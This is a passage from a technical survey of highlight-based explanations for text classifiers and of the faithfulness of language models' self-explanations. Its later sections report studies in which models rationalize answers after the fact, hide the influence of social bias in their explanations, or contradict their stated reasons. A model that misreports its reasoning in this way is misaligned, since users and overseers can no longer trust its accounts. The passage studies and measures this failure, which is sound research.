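"Sturdy" is the shortest addition that restores "positive". "Nice" passed the simple check but fails here because it doesn't outweigh "expensive". This result doesn't depend on which words the buyer chose. In this review, six highlights with at least one scored word give "negative", and "sturdy" is the only single word that turns any of them positive. "Nice" works only if the buyer marks nothing.

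The formula applies when the user's words produce the foil. In step 3 of their later manual procedure, Jacovi and Goldberg reverse this condition and search for an addition when the words do *not* produce the foil. This looks like a slip, because their automatic procedure and all their printed examples follow the formula.

A contrastive highlight lets the buyer make a specific objection. Because the predictor output "negative" for "expensive" alone, the buyer cannot complain that it failed to treat the word as a criticism, but can still argue that sturdiness should not outweigh the price. If the output had been "positive", the buyer could reasonably have objected that the predictor misclassified the word.

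The method can also uncover "Iran". If the user asks why the film review is not positive and marks "interesting", the predictor computes +2 and outputs "positive". Adding "disappointed" lowers the sum to +1, which is still positive, while adding "Iran" lowers it to −1, so the program returns "Iran". But this result depends on which words the user marks. Suppose instead that "interesting" and "history" each score +1, and the user marks only "interesting". Adding "disappointed" then brings the sum to 0, which counts as negative. Either word now satisfies the formula, so the program may return "disappointed", the more respectable reason, instead of "Iran".

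Finding the shortest addition takes many runs. Jacovi and Goldberg use brute force, trying every word, then every pair, and so on. If the user marks one word of a 100-word text, there are 99 single words to try, 4,851 pairs and 156,849 groups of three. The search is manageable when one word is enough, as in their best example, but not when the label depends on many words together.

That example comes from the automatic version of the method, which needs no highlight from the user. For each foil, a program looks for the longest highlight that makes the classifier predict the foil, then for the shortest addition that restores the original label. A BERT classifier had labelled an AG News item as science and technology, although the correct label was business. The headline was "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". With "business" as the foil, the program found that the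 classifier labelled the item correctly when the headline was removed. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to cause the error again.

A developer learns from this that the headline misled the classifier, and which of the headline's words could mislead it. Jacovi and Goldberg chose their examples from the classifier's errors to illustrate the method. They did not measure how often its output is useful or test it with users.

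### Several highlights may suffice

The Siemens example has three different one-word answers to the same question. This is to be expected from the automatic version, because the longest highlight that produces the foil leaves out as few words as possible. If there are only two labels, putting back any omitted word must restore the original label, because otherwise a longer highlight would have produced the foil.

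So a contrastive highlight can also contain a word that did not decide the label by itself. Suppose the toy review also called the base "strong", with a score of +3. The sum is then +5, and removing "sturdy" leaves +2, which is still positive. The program has to leave out both "strong" and "sturdy" to get a negative label. Adding either back gives +2, so the program can return "sturdy" alone, even though the label would have been the same without it.

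Carter and colleagues therefore look for a collection of highlights that share no words. Each must be sufficient by itself, with no word to spare, and what remains of the text after removing them all must no longer be sufficient. Their program finds the collection as follows:

1. It masks one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the model's score for the label least, until no words are left.
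2. It puts words back in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. These words form one highlight.
3. It sets them aside and repeats the procedure on the rest of the text, until the rest falls below the threshold.

In the review with "strong", the program returns "strong" and "sturdy" as separate highlights. In the original toy review, it returns only "sturdy", because the remaining words give −1. "Nice" alone would not be a complete collection, because the review is still positive without it. The requirement about the remaining text therefore excludes the trivial highlight, so no foil is needed.

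One of the beer reviews praises the smell at length, mentioning vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup and toffee. The program found three separate highlights in it, each sufficient for the network to predict a good rating for aroma. A user who saw only one highlight might reasonably think the prediction depended on those words, although either of the other two would have been enough. Showing all three corrects that impression but does not reveal how the network combined them when it processed the whole review.

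Carter and colleagues also used such highlights to compare networks. They trained a second, different network on the same task and found that highlights sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. Many of the second network's highlights consisted of general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which suggested that it had not learned to separate smell from taste and other qualities. This would help a developer choose between the two networks, and words that merely looked convincing to a person would not have revealed it. Even the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma often failed to reproduce the first network's prediction.

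### Fragments unlike the training texts

Every check so far runs the predictor on fragments such as "sturdy expensive", which are unlike the complete texts in its training data. Zheng and colleagues object to contrastive highlights because the predictor's output for such fragments may be arbitrary.

The toy classifier cannot have this problem, because each word counts the same whatever the other words are, but real networks can. Feng and colleagues tested a network that answered questions about a paragraph. For "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78. When they removed every word of the question except "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As a highlight of the question, "did" would pass verification easily. They also showed people shortened texts like this one beside versions with words removed at random, and people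 preferred each kind about half the time.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard this experiment as a successful use of their approach for debugging, since it shows what these models accept as evidence. That is reasonable for developers, who need to know that a network will answer confidently when given only the word "did". The experiment is less useful to a user who wants to know why the network gave that answer to the full question.

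One could reply that the predictor's output on a fragment is a fact about the predictor, however strange the fragment. Hase and colleagues accept that removing the words causes the change in a given model's output, but they object that people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its data. Developers might train BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then explain its labels by replacing each word with a placeholder. The placeholder was never a training example, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random numbers from which training started and on the developers' settings. Any explanation that uses this output depends on them too.

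Developers can reduce the problem by including fragments in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg train their predictor on randomly highlighted texts as well as complete ones. They also chose BERT because it was originally trained to fill in masked words, which prepares it for texts with gaps. Zheng and colleagues do not mention these precautions in their objection.

Hase and colleagues measured the effect of such training. For each text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy rose by up to 22.9 percentage points on masked texts but fell by 0.7 points on complete texts, averaged over six datasets. So although verification doesn't lower the accuracy of a finished predictor, preparing the predictor for it may lower accuracy slightly.

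On SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the training also made sufficient highlights harder to find. The random search had found highlights that preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence, but with the retrained model, the best ones lost about 15 percentage points. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar fragments make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme. Some highlights probably seemed sufficient for the ordinary model because of this effect. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets they report.

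Feng and colleagues tried a different remedy, training their models to be uncertain about the shortened texts. After this training, the average length of the shortest questions that still produced the same answer rose from 2.27 words to 4.97, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. Five words are still few, but a reader is more likely to make sense of five than of two.

Neither remedy fully solves the problem. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee to remove the influence of random starting numbers. A selector does not mark words at random, and it may search thousands of fragments and return the one that produces the predictor's strangest response.

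A select-then-predict system has an advantage here because its predictor trains on the same kind of fragments that it later receives. However, this training also lets the predictor learn the selector's code. Training on random masks prevents this, but leaves the predictor less familiar with the highlights it will receive.

### Objections to post-hoc explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, opposes explaining opaque models after the fact, at least when decisions have serious consequences. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

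An explanation that correctly predicts a model's output may still use different information from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the program's scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the simple model approximates the scores without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

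This argument applies to LIME, which also fits a simple model to a complicated one. It does not apply in the same way to predict-select-verify. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates the original. Verification runs the original predictor, so whether it outputs "positive" for "sturdy" can be checked without any approximation. But a reader may infer too much from this result, for example that "sturdy" was the only word that mattered.

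Her complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer. She shows a photograph of a dog with two maps of the areas that influenced a network's output, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they cannot explain why the network chose either label. A verified highlight avoids this failure, since the same words cannot be verified for two labels. But it still only identifies words that lead to a label, without showing how the network gets from one to the other.

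Rudin would rather developers build models that people can follow, like the toy classifier. She reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. This is a strong argument for using such models in courts, where the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, but a weaker one for text, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it. She accepts that complex networks have brought major gains in image recognition, where individual pixels mean little, though she thinks developers can make even those networks more understandable without losing accuracy.

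### The case for selecting first

Zheng and colleagues also want people to be able to follow the model, but they would start with the selector, which they want to gather evidence for every label. In the toy review, it would mark "nice", "sturdy", "expensive" and "flimsy", and the predictor would add up their scores. Unlike a verified highlight of "sturdy", this selection would let the reader see the complaints as well as the praise, and know that the predictor had received nothing else.

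The design works only if people understand the selector well enough to rule out a hidden decision. Zheng and colleagues add that an explanation should help people understand how a model gets from its input to its output. To understand this, people need to know both how the highlight came from the text and how it led to the label.

Their experiments suggest that existing selectors are far from this ideal. They trained two select-then-predict systems on sentences from film reviews, one following Lei and colleagues and the other following Bastings and colleagues. They then replaced single words with others of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The marked words changed in 22.6% of these cases for the first system and 33.5% for the second. In the second system, which was more accurate, over 70% of the changes affected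 words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

Zheng and colleagues also asked graduate students with knowledge of machine learning to predict this behavior. The students studied ten examples and then had to pick the system's real highlights from pairs of real and mismatched ones. They were right 45 times out of 80, about as often as if they had guessed.

These results count against current select-then-predict systems more than against selecting first in principle. They still matter for the choice between the two orders, because a selector that nobody understands can determine the label if it runs before the prediction, but can only present the evidence badly if it runs afterwards. The program that finds contrastive highlights meets part of Zheng and colleagues' demand, since anyone can understand the rule "find the fewest words that restore the label". However, the predictor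 remains opaque and may have used any word in the text.

Zheng and colleagues accept that passing only the marked words to the predictor does not make a system understandable, and they describe the selector they want but do not build it. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that selecting first could produce genuine summaries if the selector had no access to the final task, though they consider this hard to achieve. They also accept that predict-select-verify is useful only if the selector finds meaningful evidence, which the check alone does not ensure.

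## Language models that classify a text and mark its important words

Developers can now classify texts without training a network for the task. They can give a general language model, such as GPT-4o, a review and an instruction like "Is this review positive or negative? Quote the words that decided your answer." The reply contains a label and some quoted words, which form a highlight. One network produces both, without a separate selector and predictor, and developers can see only the order in which it writes them.

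### Label first or quotation first

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from the instruction, the review and whatever it has already written. Let x be the text, y the label and h the quotation. If the model writes the label first, the probability of its reply is

P(y | x) × P(h | x, y).

If it writes the quotation first, the probability is

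P(h | x) × P(y | x, h).

When a model gives the label first, the label is already in the conversation when the model chooses a quotation. A developer can test whether the label affects that choice by changing "positive" to "negative" before asking for the quotation. If the model then quotes "expensive" from the toy review instead of "sturdy", the choice depends on the label, and the quotation is a rationalization under the three-condition definition.

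When the model quotes first, the label can depend on the quotation, but it can also depend on the rest of the text, because x appears in the second factor too. "Expensive" and "flimsy" can lower the chance of a positive label even if the model quoted only "sturdy". The network has also processed the whole review before it writes the first quoted word, so it may already have determined the label internally. Neither order therefore guarantees that the label is predicted without access to the unmarked words, as a select-then-predict system does. To get that guarantee, a developer would have to ask for the label in a separate conversation that contains only the quotation.

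*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful. The label may causally depend on the explanation, or the explanation may correctly describe how the model reached the label. An explanation written after the label can be faithful only in the second sense.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model for an explanation may also change its decision. If the request is in the original prompt, this can happen whether the model writes the label or the quotation first. It cannot happen if the user asks for the quotation only after the model has written the label.

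### Answers settled before the reasons

Researchers have studied whether a language model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasons, but they have done so with free-text reasoning, not quotations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models four classification tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They prompted the models to reason step by step and then answer.

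For each task, Cox and colleagues recorded a vector inside the network at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged these vectors over the training examples that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored new examples by how closely their vectors pointed in the resulting direction. With random scores, a "yes" example would score higher than a "no" example half the time. For spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior, the "yes" example scored higher at least 98.8% of the time in every model. For logical deduction the figure was only 69% to 88%, and this was also the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.

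An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it, because overwhelming evidence for "yes" in a text makes the answer easy to guess. Cox and colleagues therefore added the direction to the network's vectors while the model was writing, to push it towards the wrong answer. This changed answers more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi, the footballer, is a basketball player. In others, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer did not follow from it. The push continued while the model wrote the answer itself, so some of the effect may have come from that stage rather than from the reasoning. The push rarely changed the answers of the one tested model that had been specially trained to reason before answering.

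What a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, even when the answer is predictable. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with mistaken reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. A badly chosen quotation might similarly lead a model to mislabel a text it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

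A model's reasoning may be faithful even if the model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found such matching answers mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports "implicit post-hoc rationalization" in an evaluation that included 15 frontier models. According to Cox and colleagues, the evidence comes from pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" For some kinds of question, the models tended towards a particular answer and wrote reasoning to support it without mentioning the tendency. This pattern could also arise if a model recalled different facts each time, but the paper argues that several findings point to rationalization.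 It doesn't trace the process inside the networks.

### Checking a quotation

The developer needs to check a language model's quotation against the text, because the model, unlike a selector, can produce words that are not there. If a quoted word occurs twice, as "and" does in the toy review, the developer also needs a rule for which occurrence to mark. The developer can then rerun the model on the quoted words alone, as in predict-select-verify, or on the text with those words deleted or replaced. Each rerun should start a new conversation, because the model may repeat its earlier label if that label is still in its context.

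The results mean little unless they are compared with those for the same number of randomly chosen words. Suppose a language model labels reviews exactly as the toy classifier does and quotes "sturdy" from the toy review. Two of the review's 13 words, "nice" and "sturdy", reproduce the label on their own, and only "sturdy" changes it when deleted. A randomly chosen word would therefore pass the first test 15% of the time and the second 8% of the time.

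Language models can also give different replies to the same prompt, so *From Plausible to Actionable* advises against treating a single run as definitive. If a model labels the complete review "negative" in one run out of ten, a single "negative" after deleting "sturdy" may be due to chance.

### How often the quoted words matter

Few recent studies test quoted words in text classification. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) comes closest to the deletion test. Doi and colleagues asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on the older Llama 2, to label a text and then name the most important word. In a separate conversation, they replaced that word with a placeholder and asked for the label again, a check that Madsen, Chandar and Reddy had used in 2024. The table shows how often the label changed,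 before and after Doi and colleagues trained the models to name better words.

| Task | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of news headlines | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

(7B and 13B stand for 7 and 13 billion internal numbers.)

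The low figures are partly due to the texts. When two words each suffice for the label, like "strong" and "sturdy" in the longer toy review, deleting one of them doesn't change the label. To make their training data, Doi and colleagues replaced each word of a text in turn and picked the one whose replacement most lowered the probability of the model's label. These words indicate how well a one-word answer could do. In 1,000 social media posts, replacing the picked word changed the 7B model's label 34.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the word that the model named. So most posts probably had no single word that decided the label, but where there was one, the model usually named a different word.

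Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words found by this search, and five of the six rates rose. Training on the correct labels instead brought no such improvement, so the gain did not come from the models getting better at the task. Training the 13B model on sentiment also raised its rates on the other two tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points.

The trained models may have learned which words usually matter instead of which word mattered in a particular text. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people do the same when they explain their own reactions. Doi and colleagues point out that the model trained on sentiment named words like "not" and "hate" for posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had not memorized a fixed list. But a model that had learned only which words usually matter in each task could produce the same pattern.

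Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, report much higher rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They asked the models to classify 100 reviews from each of three collections and list the most important words after the label. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

| Reviews | Average length | One word | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
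| Amazon products | 11 words | 69% | 93% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 18 words | 62% | 81% |
| Whole film reviews | 213 words | not tested | 44% |

These percentages are not comparable with those of Doi and colleagues, because Tan and colleagues asked the model to replace the words rather than just remove them. The new words were meant to reverse the sentiment, and Tan and colleagues counted how often the label changed. In the toy review, replacing "nice" with a neutral word leaves the label positive, but replacing it with "terrible" could make the label negative if "terrible" had a score of −4. The test therefore shows that new words in those places can reverse the label, which is weaker than showing that the old words produced it. Tan and colleagues did not try replacing randomly chosen words, so it is unclear how much of the 93% depends on which words were replaced.

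Doi and colleagues also tried asking the model to rewrite the review with the opposite sentiment before naming the important words. When GPT-4o named one word per film-review sentence, this raised its rate from 62% to 69%, but its rate for product reviews stayed at 69%. The new prompt for product reviews also told the model to leave out stop words, very common words such as "the". Many lists of stop words include "not", which was the most frequent word in the answers that passed their check.

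*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words that language models quote to explain their labels with the words that people mark. A revised version covers four models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral. The models labeled sentences from film reviews and news articles about forced labor, then quoted words if the label was correct. Brandl and Eberle masked more and more of the quoted or human-marked words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the models' quotations lowered it at least as much as masking the human highlights, especially when they had masked only the first tenth of the text.

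This is the best evidence that quoted words can matter to the model, but part of the effect came from the order of masking. At each step, the program masked the quoted words whose removal did the most damage. The effect was weaker when it masked them in random order. The program chose the order for the human highlights in the same way, so comparing them with the quotations is fair. The quotations also did better than two gradient-based methods, but for those the program followed each method's own ranking. These rankings often put formatting first, such as a marker that opens the text. The model needs this formatting, but it contains no information about the review.

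Because Brandl and Eberle tested only correct labels, their results do not show whether quotations help a developer understand a mistake. They also don't show whether it is better for a model to quote before or after giving the overall label. The models quoted first only in a third task, checking claims about climate change, which Brandl and Eberle left out of the masking test. An older experiment by Huang and colleagues (2023) swapped the order for ChatGPT's explanations of sentiment labels, but according to Brandl and Eberle, no method in it stood out as more faithful.

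### Influential words that go unmentioned

Another test of an explanation is to add a word that changes the label and see whether the explanation mentions it. Siegel and colleagues ran this test on free-text explanations from 75 models across three classification tasks. In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text did not settle whether he was. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

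Counting only how often explanations omit added words that changed the label would reward a model for repeating the whole text, since that mentions every influential word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted how often explanations mentioned added words that had *not* changed the label. Their combined score is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. Within each family of models, larger models scored higher. But the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, which give a model little incentive to replace the real explanation with a more acceptable one. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests may overestimate faithfulness in cases where people would disapprove of the real basis for the label.

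*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found that language models sometimes give explanations that misrepresent what influenced their answers. The study used another language model to change details of the questions and measured which details affected the answers. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of that bias, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

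In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics and general knowledge questions, not text classification. They removed one word at a time from a model's unfinished reasoning and recorded when the most probable next word changed. They then asked the same model whether removing that word would change the next word. Across three collections of questions, two Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31% to 80% of the words whose removal had changed it, and two Gemma models did so for 11% to 46%.

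Some of these changes are trivial. In one example, removing "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant", but the two words' probabilities had been close, at 14.4% and 12.1%. People who checked 150 of the words that one model had dismissed agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. The model's answers matched a sensible person's view of which words should matter, but not its own behavior. A quotation chosen this way would look good to a reader but leave out words like "greyish".

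### Predicting what the model will do next

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compare highlights with reasons the model writes, using question answering rather than classification. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. An explanation counts as useful if it makes the judge's predictions more accurate.

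To make the highlights, a program altered parts of the passage to find which most affected the answer, then inserted the top-ranked part into a fixed sentence, such as one stating that the model mainly relied on it. Hong and Roth call these sentences "verbalized feature attributions". For the other explanations, the models either answered first and then gave a short reason, or reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

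| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Marking a single word barely helped the judge, but marking a whole sentence helped a lot. Rewriting the highlights in more fluent language did not preserve this benefit and produced gains of only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

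Reasoning given before the answer helped the judge predict the models' answers much more than a reason given afterwards. The order may not explain the whole difference, because the explanations also differed in content: the models had to reason step by step in the first case and be concise in the second. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so the judge seems to have learned mostly about the passage rather than the particular model.

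*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about models' explanations of themselves. The explanations made predictions of a model's behavior more accurate by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The paper also describes a serious failure. A model explained its decision about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it contradicted its explanation and chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

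## When a highlight is honest, and how to test it

A highlight is honest if it leads readers to true beliefs about how the model made its decision. Two readers can draw different conclusions from the same marked words, so honesty depends on the caption as well as on the selector that chose the words. The caption also determines which tests the highlight needs.

### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg start from a puzzle about neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling small named components into a plan and then running it. The plan describes the computation exactly, yet other researchers called such plans unfaithful when a component's behavior did not match its name. For example, a component named "count" might actually respond to the size of the objects in a picture. Someone who sees the plan "find the dogs, count them" would know which components ran and in what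 order, but would misunderstand what "count" did.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe this kind of failure by dividing an explanation into two parts: causal attribution, the chain of events that led to the decision, and social attribution, the purpose or intention that people see behind those events. An explanation is faithful if its causal information is accurate. It has "aligned faithfulness" if the system also behaves as people expect when they see that chain of events.

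A select-then-predict system can be faithful without being aligned. The explanation "the selector marked 'nice', and the predictor then output 'positive'" may accurately describe the steps. But most readers will infer that the selector only picked out important words and that the predictor determined the label. That inference is false if the selector had already classified the text as positive.

Alignment depends on the reader and the task, so inspecting the network alone can't establish it. A highlight that misleads a customer will not mislead a developer who knows that the selector processes the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that developers should first work out what people will infer and then build a system that makes the inference true, because developers control the chain of events but not the inference. They argue for their list of eight possible claims but do not test which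 ones readers believe.

A caption also gives developers some control over the inference. It can state, for instance, that the selector ran after the predictor or that other words may have mattered. It is uncertain how much this helps, since people attributed emotions to Heider and Simmel's animated shapes even though they presumably knew they were watching shapes.

### Rewarding persuasiveness

Jacovi and Goldberg oppose requiring highlights to be convincing, even though this might prevent a selector from encoding the label in commas, which looks odd to a reader. A user wants to understand a decision, and a selector rewarded for being convincing will make wrong labels look right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

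They do not object to explanations that people can follow, because they think users who understand the steps can judge for themselves whether those steps were sensible. Zheng and colleagues go further and want people to understand how the selector chooses the highlight from the text. But an explanation that is easy to follow is often also more convincing, so anyone making the ethical argument needs a way to distinguish helping users understand from persuading them.

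One test of a highlight's honesty is whether the selector's reward favors hiding a bad reason. If the classifier labels a film review negative because of the word "Iran", a length penalty treats "Iran" and "disappointed" alike, since each is one word. But a reward for resembling human highlights favors "disappointed", so it rewards the selector for hiding the link between "Iran" and negative reviews.

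A preference for unbroken phrases is harder to judge. It makes highlights easier to read whether or not the classifier's reasons are sensible, but it would also leave out scattered commas that the classifier relied on. Developers can reasonably use it if they tell readers about it.

Researchers can also use human highlights to change the classifier instead of its explanations. Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for differences between their attention weights and a mask made by people. This raised BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments by a factor of 1.14 on topics missing from its training data, but by only 1.01 on familiar topics. Two of the other three networks did not benefit on either kind of topic. The ethical argument is weaker here, because the aim is to make the classifier use better evidence. But training can move the attention weights towards the marked words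 without stopping the network from using other words, so a human-looking highlight from such a classifier still needs testing.

### Conditions for a highlight chosen after the label

A post-hoc highlight is honest if it meets these conditions:

1. The caption states that a program chose the words after the classifier had labelled the full text.
2. The classifier that produced the label gives the same label when it runs on the marked words alone.
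3. The caption calls the words complete or decisive only if they have passed a test of that claim.
4. The caption states how the program chose among the highlights that were sufficient.

The statement about order keeps readers from complaining that the classifier ignored "flimsy", which would be wrong if the system labelled the full review. The check has to use the classifier that made the decision, because a simpler model that imitates it may reach the same label from different words. Jacovi and Goldberg build both conditions into predict-select-verify.

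The other two conditions address questions that verification doesn't settle. In the toy review, nine of the 16 possible highlights are sufficient, and a program that shows "nice" could be accurate about support while hiding the more important word. Jacovi and Goldberg use contrastive highlights to choose among the sufficient ones, but a reader still needs to know which rule the program followed. An honest caption for "sturdy" might be: "The classifier labelled the whole review positive. Either of two words gives the same label on its own. Removing this one lowers the score more."

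Some rules are harder to disclose. If a neural selector learned to imitate human highlights, its developers can say that it marks words a person would probably have marked. Readers then know that the highlight may favor respectable reasons, but not why the selector marked a particular word.

### Conditions for a highlight chosen before the label

A highlight from a select-then-predict system needs different statements and different checks:

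1. The caption states that the predictor received only the marked words, and that the selector processed the whole text.
2. Changing the unmarked words while keeping the mask fixed never changes the predictor's output.
3. The caption calls the words a neutral summary only if the developers have good evidence against a hidden decision.
4. The caption states what the selector learned to do, and from which data.

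A developer can easily test whether unmarked words affect the prediction by bypassing the selector, keeping "sturdy" marked, and replacing "expensive" and "flimsy" with other words. If the predictor's output changes, information from the unmarked words is reaching it. This could happen in a system that applies the mask after the network has mixed information between positions.

Evidence against a hidden decision is much harder to obtain. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no select-then-predict system can guarantee any of the six reasonable claims about a highlight if its selector had access to the final task during training. Experiments can expose a hidden decision, as Holvoet's did with claims and Wikipedia passages, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

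Developers can therefore meet the conditions for post-hoc highlights by running the classifier a few more times, while an honest caption for a select-first system usually has to admit some uncertainty. It might say, "The predictor received only these words. A network that had processed the whole review selected them, and it may already have determined the label." Users might want more reassurance, but the design does let them know for certain that "flimsy" did not enter the predictor's calculation, which a verified post-hoc highlight cannot do.

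### Three captions for one highlight

Suppose "sturdy" appears in bold in the toy review, next to the label "positive". Any of three captions could accompany the highlighted word. In the table, the post-hoc system is the toy classifier with "sturdy" marked after classification. The select-first system marks the highest-scoring word and passes only that word to the predictor.

| Caption | Post-hoc system | Select-first system |
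|---|---|---|
| "The model read only these words" | false | true of the predictor, false of the selector |
| "These words support the label" | true | true |
| "These words decided the label" | true | false |

The caption about reading is false for the post-hoc system because the classifier added up all four scores. For the select-first system, an accurate caption is "The predictor received only these words." Its subject can't be "the model" because the model includes a selector that processed everything.

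The caption about support is the weakest claim. In both systems, the predictor computes +3 from "sturdy" and outputs "positive". The caption would also be true of "nice", so a reader cannot conclude from it that the label depended on the marked word.

It is reasonable to say that words "decided" the label if they give that label by themselves and deleting them from the text changes the label. "Sturdy" meets this definition in the post-hoc system, because the sum without it is −1. It fails in the select-first system. Although the predictor received only "sturdy", deleting that word from the text makes the selector mark "nice" instead, and the label stays positive. To test this caption, a developer must therefore rerun the selector as well as the predictor.

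A highlight can also fail the test because the text is repetitive. In the longer review, "strong" and "sturdy" decided the label only as a pair. A highlight can pass even when the remaining words had an effect, as "expensive" and "flimsy" did by lowering the toy's sum by 2.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

These tests give yes-or-no answers, but researchers usually measure changes in probability. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human highlights and proposed a pair of scores for faithfulness. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model gives to its label j for the full text x, r the marked words, and x∖r the text without them. The scores are

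sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j.

The sufficiency score is the one Kamp and colleagues use, and low values are good. A high comprehensiveness score is good because the probability falls when the marked words are removed.

The toy classifier produces sums, which a logistic function can turn into probabilities. A sum s becomes p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the full review's sum of +2 gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. Four highlights then score as follows:

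| Marked words | Probability from these words | Sufficiency | Probability from the rest | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| sturdy | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| nice, sturdy | 0.98 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| all four | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

"Nice" and "sturdy" have clearly different comprehensiveness scores, although both pass the check for the same label. Comprehensiveness can also reveal when a highlight shows a respectable reason in place of a bad one. In the film review with scores of +2 for "interesting", −1 for "disappointed" and −3 for "Iran", the comprehensiveness score for the negative label is 0.15 for "disappointed" and 0.61 for "Iran". A developer who computed the score for every word would notice that "Iran" affects the prediction more.

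The name "comprehensiveness" is misleading, though. Only the highlight with all four scored words includes everything that affected the prediction, yet it scores lower than "sturdy" alone. The score is higher when the marked words raise the label's probability, and "expensive" and "flimsy" lower that probability, so marking them reduces the score. A high score therefore does not justify a caption such as "these are all the words that mattered".

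A low comprehensiveness score also doesn't prove that a word had no influence. "Sturdy" contributes 3 to the sum in both reviews, but in the longer review with "strong", removing it lowers the sum from +5 to +2 and its comprehensiveness is only 0.11. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### What the sufficiency score captures

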